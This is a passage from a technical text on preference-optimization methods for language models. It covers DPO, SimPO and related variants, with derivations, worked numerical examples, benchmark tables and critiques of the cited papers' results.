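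SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the original tests. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods the same way and found no such gap among pairwise methods. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) also reports a tiny difference in a small study of math problems. Qwen2 7B solved 54.9% of the MATH benchmark's 5,000 test problems after SimPO and 54.6% after DPO, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

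### Maximum-entropy training on fresh text

SimPO trains on fixed pairs, which keeps the policy near texts that someone has compared. Çağatan and Akgün tested training without this constraint, using reinforcement learning on summaries sampled from the current model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR and replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, −(β/|y|) ln π(y|x), added to the reward model's score. They divided by the length because a model could otherwise increase the bonus by writing longer summaries.

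These runs have the same target optimum as SimPO without a margin. The training code treats the bonus as part of the reward and does not differentiate through it. A flexible policy therefore stops changing only when R(x, y) − (β/|y|) ln π(y|x) is the same for every completion, and this condition is SimPO's reward equation.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, models of all three sizes soon began to exploit the reward model when trained with only the entropy bonus. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models. The smallest improved on its starting point at 10⁻⁷, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point with any bonus coefficient, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

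In the smallest model, the entropy bonus shrank in stable runs and grew in failed runs. Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign so that the reward favored low entropy. This prevented the failure in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶ but not in the middle one. Tighter limits on the size of each update did not help the middle model either.

Their explanation is that a KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back to the reference, while the entropy bonus has no comparable effect. The link to a uniform reference suggests that the bonus does pull the policy, but toward random tokens, and from the first step, because a fine-tuned model is already far from random. This fits the growing bonus in the failed runs. The evidence is limited to one task and one run per setting, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

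Çağatan and Akgün also suggest why SimPO works on fixed data. DPO subtracts the reference term ln[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] from each pair's difference in log-likelihoods. During DPO training of the smallest model, this term stayed within a narrow range, so a constant margin might have a similar effect. But they plotted batch averages, which vary much less than the values for individual pairs, so the plot can't show whether the term is similar across pairs.

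### Keeping a pair's total probability fixed

Im and colleagues address a different problem with the averaged loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a model can reduce it even as both answers become less likely. Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt, and nothing else in the data fixes how likely the two answers should be overall.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss. Write m(y) for the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities under the policy and m_ref(y) for the same quantity under the reference. The penalty is

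λ ( ln[ (m(y_w) + m(y_l)) / (m_ref(y_w) + m_ref(y_l)) ] )².

The penalty is zero when the sum of the two geometric means is the same as before training. Im and colleagues call averaged DPO with this penalty N-DPO. They call SimPO with the penalty N-SimPO, which, unlike SimPO, uses the reference.

With enough data, this penalty would conflict with the objective. Suppose both answers have reward R. The optimum of averaged DPO multiplies both geometric means by exp((R − c)/β), so the penalty there is λ((R − c)/β)². In the running example, it is 0.71λ for S and ac, even though both should lose probability because they are below the baseline. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that every pair is about as good as the baseline. That is a reasonable guess for a prompt with only one pair, because the data contain no information about the other answers.

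Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change, in points, on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Mistral 7B, win rate | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | OLMo 7B, win rate | Mistral, benchmarks | Llama, benchmarks | OLMo, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
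| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3% | 26.7% | 5.2% | −3.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% | 25.5% | 8.7% | −3.4 | +3.7 | −4.8 |

N-DPO improves on DPO in every column. The abstract reports a gain in win rate of more than 20% for Llama, but the gain calculated from these figures is 15%. The penalty helps SimPO in some columns and hurts it in others.

N-DPO adds both averaging and a penalty to DPO, and an ablation with λ = 0 removes the penalty to separate their effects. Adding the penalty to averaged DPO raised the win rate by 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. Subtracting these from N-DPO's total gains would attribute almost nothing to averaging on Mistral and OLMo, and 2.3 points on Llama. But N-DPO's own win rates in the ablation differ from those in the main results by 2 to 4 points, in both directions. With that much variation,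 the experiment can't establish whether averaging helps when there is a reference.

Im and colleagues also looked at which tokens lose probability. In a sample of 58,655 tokens from the Mistral model after DPO, the 5% with the largest drops accounted for about two-thirds of the total decline. N-DPO made the extreme drops smaller for Llama and OLMo, and OLMo's largest drop in log-probability shrank from 57 to 28. Mistral's largest drop grew from 23 to 40, so smaller outliers can't fully explain N-DPO's better scores.

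### An explicit length penalty

A developer who is mainly worried about long answers can penalize length directly. Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in J and repeat the derivation of DPO. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (R(x, y) − α|y|) / β ),

and the loss, known as R-DPO, adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the difference inside the logistic function. This term resembles SimPO's margin, but it changes sign when the two answers trade places. The two choice probabilities still sum to one, and the loss still infers the correct log-odds. During training, pairs in which the shorter answer won get more weight.

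The penalty α applies to each token, like c(x) in the backup for averaged losses, but the developer chooses α, which is the same for every prompt, and length does not multiply the reward. In the running example with β = 1 and α = ln 2, the optimal probabilities are 0.444 for S, 0.444 for ab and 0.111 for ac. A length penalty changes the odds only between answers of different lengths, so the odds of ab against ac remain 4 to 1, as in ordinary DPO, whereas averaging raises them to 16 to 1.

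Park and colleagues tested the length penalty with Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpful and harmless behavior. In both datasets, the answers people preferred were 3 or 4 tokens longer on average. Ordinary DPO exaggerated this difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty brought lengths much closer to those of the fine-tuned model without significantly changing the win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Among runs with equal average length, a low β with the penalty beat a high β without it by almost 20% on the dialogues and almost 15% on TL;DR.

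On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training only increased the length and the KL divergence. With the penalty, the win rate rose throughout two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence.

The cause of the long answers seems to lie outside the training data. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset. On answers written by the trained models, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance, even in models trained with the penalty. The network had extrapolated a weak preference for length to texts longer than any in its training comparisons. Averaging is not guaranteed to prevent this either.

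R-DPO did less well in the tests by Meng and colleagues. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than DPO's in three settings and lower in one, for an average gain of 0.8 points. It was 3.6 to 4.8 points lower than SimPO's. This win rate already corrects for length, so a method that mainly shortens answers can improve it less.

### Averaged DPO in a recent math model

Developers continue to use averaged DPO with a reference. For *Limite 1B*, a one-billion-parameter math model, they applied it after distillation (training on a larger model's solutions) and before reinforcement learning. The stage was short, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the winning solutions, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the losing ones.

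The results depend heavily on how many tokens the model may generate. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens, the DPO stage raised accuracy on all seven math benchmarks, by 4.2 to 9.5 points. With half that limit, it raised accuracy on three and lowered it on four. Doubling the limit added 1.6 points on average before DPO and 9.7 after it.

The most likely reason is that DPO made the solutions much longer, so the lower limit cut many of them off. Averaging may have contributed to the added length, since its optimum favors longer answers among those above the baseline. But the winning solutions may also have been longer than the losing ones, and the evaluations at the two limits used different concurrency settings. No run used summed log-ratios on the same pairs, so we can't tell how much averaging contributed.

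## Changing the reference, the discount or the regularizer

Averaging log-likelihoods changes how a reward turns into a policy. Developers also change this step when they replace the reference between rounds of training, weight early tokens more than late ones, or use a penalty other than KL. We can work out the effect of each change from the optimality operator or the Bellman equation.

### Using the last model as the next reference

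Preference training often runs in rounds, with new pairs for each round. The developer can keep the original reference or replace it with the model from the last round. If the reference moves, each round applies T_R to the result of the round before. T_R multiplies every probability by exp(R/β) and rescales, so after k rounds with rewards R₁ to R_k the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (R₁ + … + R_k) / β ).

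If the reward is the same in every round, a single round with β/k in place of β would give the same policy. Each round penalizes only the distance from the previous model, so nothing limits the total distance from the original one. In the running example, with β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Completion | Reference | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
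| ab | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| ac | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.015 |

Running k rounds of DPO is equivalent to running one round with k times the reward, whether or not the log-ratios are averaged over tokens. With more rounds, the policy therefore converges to the answers with the highest reward, and tied answers keep the odds they had under the original reference.

The reward may also change between rounds even if the judges stay the same. IPO's inferred reward depends on which pairs the data contain, so it can shift as the model that writes the completions improves.

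Geist and colleagues analyzed moving references for general decision problems. In each iteration of their scheme, the new policy maximizes the expected q value minus the divergence from the previous policy. Optimization researchers know this update as mirror descent, with q in the role of the negative gradient. When we treat a whole completion as one action, their main lemma bounds how far each round falls short of the best answer y°:

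R(x, y°) − E_π_(k+1)[R] ≤ β [ KL(π° ‖ π_k) − KL(π° ‖ π_(k+1)) ],

where π° always writes y°. Adding this up over the rounds cancels all the intermediate divergences. The shortfalls of all the rounds together therefore never exceed β ln(1/π_ref(y°|x)), and their average falls at least as fast as 1/k. In the example this bound is ln 4, or 1.39. The actual shortfalls are 0.59, 0.22, 0.06 and so on, which sum to 0.90. With a fixed reference and the same β, the shortfall would be 0.59 in every round.

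### Averaging the errors of several rounds

Each round infers its reward R_i from a limited number of labels, so R_i is the true reward plus an error. The policy depends on the sum of the R_i. After k rounds, this sum is k times the true reward plus a total error. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, the total error has standard deviation s√k, so the error relative to the reward shrinks by a factor of √k.

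A developer could also keep the original reference and lower β to β/k in round k. Without errors, this gives the same sequence of policies. But with errors, the policy depends only on the latest R_k, multiplied by k, so the standard deviation of the error is also multiplied by k, to ks. After four rounds with s = 0.5 and β = 1, the standard deviation of the error in an answer's log-odds is 1 with a moving reference and 2 with a fixed one. This comparison assumes that each round uses only its own labels. Training once on the pairs from all four rounds would also average the errors.

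The theorem of Geist and colleagues for multi-step problems captures part of this effect. Their bound uses the average size of the errors over all iterations, so late errors don't dominate, but a positive error can't offset a negative one. They point out that the bound for an earlier method, dynamic policy programming, does allow cancellation because it uses the size of the summed errors. They left open whether that analysis extends to their framework. *ShinRL* (2021), which presents a software library for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, cites a 2020 analysis of KL regularization by Vieillard and colleagues, *Leverage the Average*, whose title refers to this kind of averaging.

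Averaging doesn't help with errors that repeat. Suppose judges overrate confident answers by 0.1 in every round, and β is 0.1. One round multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e, or about 2.7, and three rounds multiply them by about 20. The fixed reference would limit this growth, which is one reason to keep it.

### Keeping part of the original reference

A compromise is to use a reference that lies between the latest model and the original one. Let the reference for the next round be proportional to π_k^(1−α) π_ref^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The next policy is then

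π_(k+1) ∝ π_k^(1−α) π_ref^α exp(R/β).

If π_k is proportional to π_ref exp(mR/β) for some number m, then the next policy has the same form with (1 − α)m + 1 in place of m. Starting from m = 0, this number approaches 1/α. The fixed point is

π ∝ π_ref exp( R / (αβ) ),

which is the optimum of ordinary DPO with αβ in place of β. With α = 1/2, the successive values of m are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and the limit is 2. In the running example, this anchored scheme therefore converges to the policy in the "two rounds" column, with probability 0.842 for ab.

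The same result follows from the objective. Using the mixed reference is equivalent to penalizing the policy by (1 − α)β times its KL divergence from the latest model plus αβ times its KL divergence from the original one. At a fixed point the latest model is the policy itself, so the first penalty is zero and only the second remains. Geist and colleagues note that some algorithms combine a fixed regularizer with a moving one and that their theory does not cover this case. The recursion above covers it for a single choice among completions.

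Anchoring also limits how much the errors average out. The policy weights the reward from j rounds ago by (1 − α)^j, so older rounds count less. After many rounds, the relative error approaches √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single round, or 0.23 times for α = 0.1. A fully moving reference would eventually reduce the relative error to zero, but nothing would then limit how far the policy drifts over the rounds.

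The exponents have to apply to the probabilities of whole completions. In a loss, the developer can take the weighted sum of the two models' log-probabilities and ignore the normalizing constant, which is the same for both answers. If the developer instead mixes the two models' token distributions and renormalizes after each token, every state contributes its own constant, and these don't cancel because the two answers pass through different states.

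### Discounting later tokens

The token-level MDP has so far had a discount factor of 1. With a lower γ, the KL-regularized Bellman equation for one token becomes

β ln[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − V(s).

Multiply the equation for the token at position t by γ^t, counting from zero, and add. The values cancel as before, which leaves

Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) = V(x) + Σ_t γ^t β ln[π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

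A preference loss that weights the log-ratio at position t by γ^t fits judges who compare discounted sums of token rewards. Its optimal policy maximizes the discounted reward minus a discounted KL penalty. *Advantage Matching* (2026) defines the objective for reinforcement learning on language models this way, with γ^t on both the reward and the KL penalty. If only the rewards were discounted, the discounted sum would replace R, and ordinary DPO would be the right loss.

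Judges who rate the whole answer don't discount later rewards. Suppose their preferences follow the running example's rewards, so that they prefer ab to either S or ac with odds of 4 to 1, but training uses γ = 1/2. For the discounted total of ab to equal ln 4, token b must have a reward of 2 ln 4. The value after "a" is then ln 8.5, and discounting halves this value when it is carried back to the prompt.

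| Completion | Ordinary DPO | Discounted DPO, γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| ab | 0.571 | 0.701 |
| ac | 0.143 | 0.044 |

The discounted version chooses b over c with odds of 16 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for ordinary DPO. As with Se-DPO's credits, a smaller weight means a weaker penalty. Discounting therefore changes late tokens more than early ones at the optimum, even though it gives early tokens larger gradients during training.

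Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the discounted loss as D2PO in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* and derived it from a discounted Bellman equation. They found that DPO changes the next-token distribution most near the start of an answer and that models are already confident about later tokens, so they wanted training to concentrate on the early ones. They also proved an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short. One term of the bound decreases in γ and another increases, and they concluded that some γ strictly between 0 and 1 minimizes the bound. This doesn't follow in general, because the bound keeps falling as γ rises to 1 if the trained policy is close enough to the optimal one.

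They trained three instruction-tuned models on pairs of the models' own answers, which a reward model had ranked. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard. D2PO used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.98.

| Model | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6%, 42.4% | 49.9%, 45.2% | 53.5%, 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4%, 56.7% | 57.1%, 65.2% | 59.7%, 66.4% |
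| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 53.3%, 59.0% | 57.3%, 63.6% | 62.1%, 62.3% |

D2PO's gains in the abstract, 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, are over DPO at β = 0.1. Over DPO at the better β, D2PO gains 2.7 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the difference ranges from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

β is especially important here because D2PO, by default, counts positions from the beginning of the prompt. After a 100-token prompt, the first token of the answer has weight 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, so a β of 0.1 is effectively 0.013 before any discounting within the answer. This is close to the value that worked better for DPO. Counting from the start of the answer still beat DPO at β = 0.1 but did much worse than the default, and Shao and colleagues concluded that the scale of the weights matters a lot.

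The same confound affects their test of γ above 1, which they interpret as evidence that emphasizing late tokens is harmful. With γ = 1.01, a 100-token prompt multiplies β by 2.7, and the factor grows with each token of the answer. Training changed the models' length-controlled win rates by no more than 2 points, as one would expect if the penalty were too strong. Rescaling β to keep the average weight constant would distinguish the two explanations.

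A weight of t^(−γ), which falls more slowly than the exponential weight γ^t, scored 57.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 71.2% on Arena-Hard with Gemma, compared with 59.7% and 66.4% for γ^t. Both weights depend only on the text so far, so each corresponds to a KL penalty whose strength varies by position. Shao and colleagues also tried a linear decline to zero and a sharp cutoff, both of which did worse. Neither has this interpretation, because the point where the weight reaches zero depends on the answer's final length, which is not yet determined while the model is writing. Tokens beyond that point also have no penalty.

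### The token-level identity for any regularizer

To see which other weights and penalties have an objective behind them, we need the token-level identity for a general regularizer Ω. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't improve the bracket in the regularized backup. For every token with positive probability, q(s, a) minus the derivative of Ω with respect to π(a|s) must therefore equal the same number, λ. Write ∇Ω(a) for that derivative. Averaging over the policy gives λ = Σ_a π(a)[q(a) − ∇Ω(a)], while the value of the state is V = Σ_a π(a) q(a) − Ω(π). Subtracting V from q(a) = λ + ∇Ω(a) gives

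q(s, a) − V(s) = ∇Ω(a) − Σ_a′ π(a′|s) ∇Ω(a′) + Ω(π(·|s)).

Call the right side τ(s, a). It depends only on the policy and the regularizer. With γ = 1, the left side is r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), so adding up over a completion gives

total reward = V(x) + Σ_t τ(s_t, a_t).

Every differentiable regularizer thus has its own direct preference loss, in which the sum of τ replaces β times the log-ratio. For KL, ∇Ω(a) is β(ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + 1) and its average is Ω + β, so τ(s, a) reduces to the usual β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)].

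Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that τ is a reward for which the given policy is optimal. They were looking for rewards that explain an expert's behavior in control problems, not for preference losses. Geist and colleagues had already shown how to recover such a reward, but their formula needs the relation between q values and policy in closed form, which exists for only a few regularizers. Evaluating τ requires only Ω and its derivatives. The proof by Jeon and colleagues also shows what replaces the KL divergence from π* in the objective. If τ is the reward, the objective of any other policy equals minus the sum of its Bregman divergences from the optimal policy, one for each state it visits. (The Bregman divergence is the gap between Ω and its tangent, which for the KL penalty is β times the KL divergence.)

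The average of τ over the policy's own tokens is always Ω(π). For KL, τ has no other constant, but for most regularizers it contains a term that is the same for every token in a state and differs between states. This term cancels at the prompt, where both answers start, but not after the answers diverge.

### Weights that depend on the token

Suppose a loss multiplies each log-ratio by a positive weight w. If w depends only on the text so far, the objective has a KL penalty of strength wβ in that state, as with Se-DPO's credits when they ignore the chosen token. If w also depends on the token, the natural candidate is the regularizer whose derivative is βw(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]:

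Ω(π) = β Σ_a w(a) { π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − π(a) + π_ref(a) }.

The identity then gives

τ(s, a) = β w(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β Σ_a′ w(a′) [π(a′) − π_ref(a′)].

If all the weights in a state are equal, the last sum is zero, because both distributions sum to one. Otherwise it varies from state to state, and a loss that only reweights the log-ratios leaves that sum out.

No other smooth penalty solves the problem. In the running example, a penalty that produced the weighted loss would need mixed second derivatives that differ by β(w(c) − w(b))/π(a), where π(a) is the probability of the first token "a". Mixed second derivatives of a smooth function are equal, so b and c must have the same weight. The weighted loss still has a definite optimal policy, which one can find state by state, working backward from the ends of the texts, but that policy doesn't maximize the judges' reward minus a penalty.

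*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of this kind. It first trains an ordinary DPO model and computes token scores, r̂, which are β times that model's log-ratios. In a second run, it weights each token's log-ratio by 1 + αr̂ in the winning answer and by 1 − αr̂ in the losing one. These weights are meant to reinforce the good tokens of the winner most and suppress the bad tokens of the loser most.

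Zhu and colleagues' derivation treats each token as a separate decision, which leaves a normalizing constant for every state. The constants add up to a term δ for each pair, so the probability that the winner wins is σ(φ + δ), where φ is the difference of weighted log-ratios. Their theorem removes δ on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the policy and σ is increasing, so any change that raises σ(φ) also raises σ(φ + δ). The argument holds for one pair with one label, but it doesn't make the two losses equivalent. If judges prefer an answer four times in five and δ is 1, the loss with δ is lowest at φ = 0.39, and the loss without it at φ = 1.39. The same argument would justify dropping the reference model's log-probabilities from DPO, since they don't depend on the policy either.

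Using different weights for winners and losers causes a further problem, because an answer's score then depends on its label. If the policy equals the first DPO model and both runs use the same β, the argument of the logistic function is DPO's usual reward difference plus α times the sum of r̂² over all tokens in both answers. This extra term is positive whichever answer won, so the loss can be low even if the policy ranks the pair no better than before.

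The extra term may help explain why TGDPO performs well even when trained to convergence. DPO and SimPO usually do best well before their loss converges. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B until convergence, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, about where the model had started, and SimPO's fell from 39.8% to 4.6%. TGDPO reached 43.9% at convergence, and converged in far fewer steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the token rewards already separate good tokens from bad. Another possible explanation is that the extra term makes TGDPO's loss small before the policy has moved very far.

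Across four combinations of model and labels, TGDPO's win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. Token scores from two DPO models of very different quality gave nearly the same final results. However, TGDPO uses two training runs, and the experiments don't include a second run of plain DPO with the first model as its reference. By the formula for repeated rounds, a second run would also strengthen whatever the first had learned.

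### Penalties on whole answers and on tokens

By the chain rule, a completion's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a KL penalty on whole completions is the same as one applied at every token. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its values with a KL penalty at every step, which for text gives the same objective as DPO's.

Other divergences have no such chain rule. A large family of penalties has the form β Σ π_ref f(u), where u = π/π_ref and f is convex. Applied to whole completions, the penalty has the derivative βf′(u), and the rest of τ is the same for every completion of a prompt. The loss for a pair is therefore

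h( β f′(u(y_w)) − β f′(u(y_l)) ).

This is the basis of f-DPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u ln u. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), has f(u) = −ln u and an implicit reward of −β/u. Half the chi-squared divergence has f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 and an implicit reward of βu, up to a constant. Chi-squared preference optimization combines this penalty with KL, which gives an implicit reward of β(u + ln u). The running example shows how the optima differ at β = 1.

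| Completion | KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Chi-squared plus KL | Chi-squared per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.286 | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.407 | 0.267 |
| ab | 0.571 | 0.586 | 0.510 | 0.389 | 0.621 |
| ac | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.113 |

The penalties differ more when rewards are far apart. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one has a reward higher by 10β, KL gives the worse answer a probability of about 0.005%, because probabilities fall exponentially with the reward gap. Forward KL gives it nearly 5%, because probabilities fall only in inverse proportion. Under the chi-squared penalty, u rises linearly with the reward, and answers below a threshold get probability zero. The probability of an answer that the reference rarely writes can therefore grow only linearly with an overestimated reward, whereas under KL it can grow exponentially. Adding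 KL to chi-squared keeps this limit on large ratios and gives every answer some probability.

The last column applies the chi-squared penalty to each token instead of to the whole completion. S and ac have the same reward, and the completion penalty keeps S twice as likely as ac, while the per-token penalty makes S 2.4 times as likely. The two objectives differ because chi-squared depends on the ratio u itself, and token ratios multiply along an answer. If the average ratio is 1.01 at every step, the average ratio for a 500-token answer is about 145, while the sum of the per-token penalties stays small.

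Long answers also make the loss for whole completions hard to use. If each token of a 200-token answer gains 0.1 in log-probability, u is about 485 million, and so is the implicit reward divided by β. The per-token version avoids such large numbers, but its τ includes a constant for each state, and computing that constant requires both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. Replacing the logarithm with f′ at each token without including these constants would again give a loss with no matching penalty.

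### Token-level DPO

A loss can also include constants for each state while keeping the KL penalty. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a different objective. In each state, their method, TDPO, chooses the next-token distribution that maximizes the reference policy's advantage minus a KL penalty. The solution is

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_ref(s, a)/β),

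where Q_ref is the expected reward if the reference policy writes the rest of the answer. This is the policy from the first section that gives ab a probability of 8/15 instead of the optimal 4/7, so it is one step of improvement on the reference rather than the optimum of J.

The preference loss follows from the same kind of telescoping sum. The reference's advantage for a token is β times the log-ratio minus the average of that quantity under the reference, and this average is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π) in each state. So the total reward is, up to a constant for the prompt,

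β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β Σ_t KL(π_ref(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t)).

For ab, the two terms are 0.758 and 0.282. Adding the reference's expected reward at the prompt, 0.347, gives ln 4, apart from rounding.

In the exact loss, which Zeng and colleagues call TDPO₁, the second term adds to the winner's score, so training pushes the forward KL divergence up along the winning answer and down along the losing one. They nonetheless describe the term as a constraint that keeps the model close to the reference. They noticed the effect, and their revised loss, TDPO₂, blocks the gradient through the winner's divergence and multiplies the remaining difference by a factor α, usually 0.5.

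After this change, the divergence does restrain the model. When the policy already predicts the judges' choices correctly for a pair, the gradients of the log-ratios cancel on average over the labels, but a term that reduces the forward KL divergence on both answers remains. TDPO₂ therefore fits the preferences slightly less well but keeps the policy closer to the reference. Its optimum is no longer the one-step improvement from which the loss was derived.

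Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and measured accuracy against the preferred answers, together with the entropy of 25 sampled responses per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

The forward KL version of f-DPO gave more varied but less accurate answers than DPO. This fits its slower decline in probability for worse answers. TDPO₂ gave the most varied and most accurate answers. In a test on positive movie reviews with GPT-2 Large, both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO at the same KL divergence, although values of α of 1 or more made the reward harder to improve.

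TDPO's advantage over DPO was much smaller in later tests. Zhu and colleagues used TDPO as a baseline for TGDPO, and TDPO scored within about a point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four of their main settings. Those models had already been instruction-tuned, and the benchmarks don't measure diversity, where TDPO's gain had been most consistent.

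## Checking whether a trained model matches the predicted optimum

The optimal policies in the preceding sections minimize the loss exactly, but a trained model can differ from them. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The network may also be unable to represent the optimum, and Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO can then lower the average reward even with unlimited clean labels. All prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one pair also changes the answers to other prompts. The pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible completions, and the loss doesn't determine how likely the others should be.

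### Same loss, different behavior

Suppose again that the data in the running example compare only ab with S, and judges prefer ab four times in five. With β = 1, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of π(ab) to π(S) and is lowest when that ratio is 2. Both policies below have this ratio, so both have the minimum expected loss of 0.50.

| Policy | S | ab | ac | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
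| Optimal | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Drifted | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −1.20 |

The second policy almost always writes ac, which no judge has seen. Its J is far below the reference policy's 0.35, but more training on these pairs would not correct the policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a similar example with two contradictory labels and also looked for the effect in training. They trained small recurrent networks on a single preference between two paths through a tree, and DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data. Good answers can also be missing from the preference pairs, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO then has no explicit gradient to make them more likely.

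Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage different methods need. Suppose the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's answers. DPO's shortfall in J is then at most of order C√ε, where C is an upper limit on π/π_ref for every policy and every answer. Without such a limit, there is no guarantee. A policy can slightly underestimate the reward of everything the reference writes and put the leftover probability on an answer the reference never writes, which makes the KL divergence infinite. (A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so for a language model the divergence would be large but finite.)

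RLHF needs the limit on π/π_ref only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it estimates the KL penalty on the model's own samples and its reward model can't output arbitrarily large values. The requirement still matters because a small KL divergence does not guarantee a bounded π/π_ref, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes. For example, if a policy gives 1% probability to an answer with reference probability e^(−50), the ratio is about 5 × 10¹⁹, but the divergence can be below 0.5.

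Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, adds to DPO a KL penalty estimated on unlabeled samples from the current model. With Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, HyPO reduced the KL divergence to the reference from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Some of DPO's movement away from the reference therefore did not improve the summaries.

### Why preferred answers become less likely

During DPO training, the likelihood of the preferred answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same on test pairs not used in training.

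One explanation starts from the average log-ratio over the reference policy's own answers. Reversing the fraction inside the logarithm changes the sign and gives a KL divergence:

E_ref[ln(π/π_ref)] = −E_ref[ln(π_ref/π)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This average is negative whenever the two policies differ. For the optimal policy in the running example, it is ½(−0.560) + ¼(0.827) + ¼(−0.560) = −0.213.

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity in their token-level paper to argue that likelihoods should fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers, so these answers resemble samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio therefore has to become negative. When the researchers skipped that fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the preferred answers stayed above zero.

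But the identity holds for every policy, and it concerns samples from the reference, which may not resemble the preferred answers. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic that both answers in a pair come from the reference, in which case the winners can gain on average. In the running example, if we draw pairs from the reference and discard those with two identical completions, the average log-ratio at the optimum is 0.11 for the winners and −0.39 for the losers. The identity also doesn't determine which answers gain the probability that others lose.

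That probability may go to a better answer outside the data. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, the reference is uniform, and the pairs compare only the first two. If the network can represent only rewards that rise in equal steps, fitting the first two determines the third. With β = 1, the second answer's probability falls from 0.33 in the reference to 0.01 at the optimum, although it wins nearly every comparison in the data, because the unseen third answer is much better. Song and colleagues give a similar example, but the rewards they print would make the unseen answer the worst. Their simulation supports the idea, since DPO raised the probability of the best of 100 answers after training only on pairs from the first 50, which did not include it. Those answers were described by 16 shared features. When answers shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of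 unseen answers regardless of their quality.

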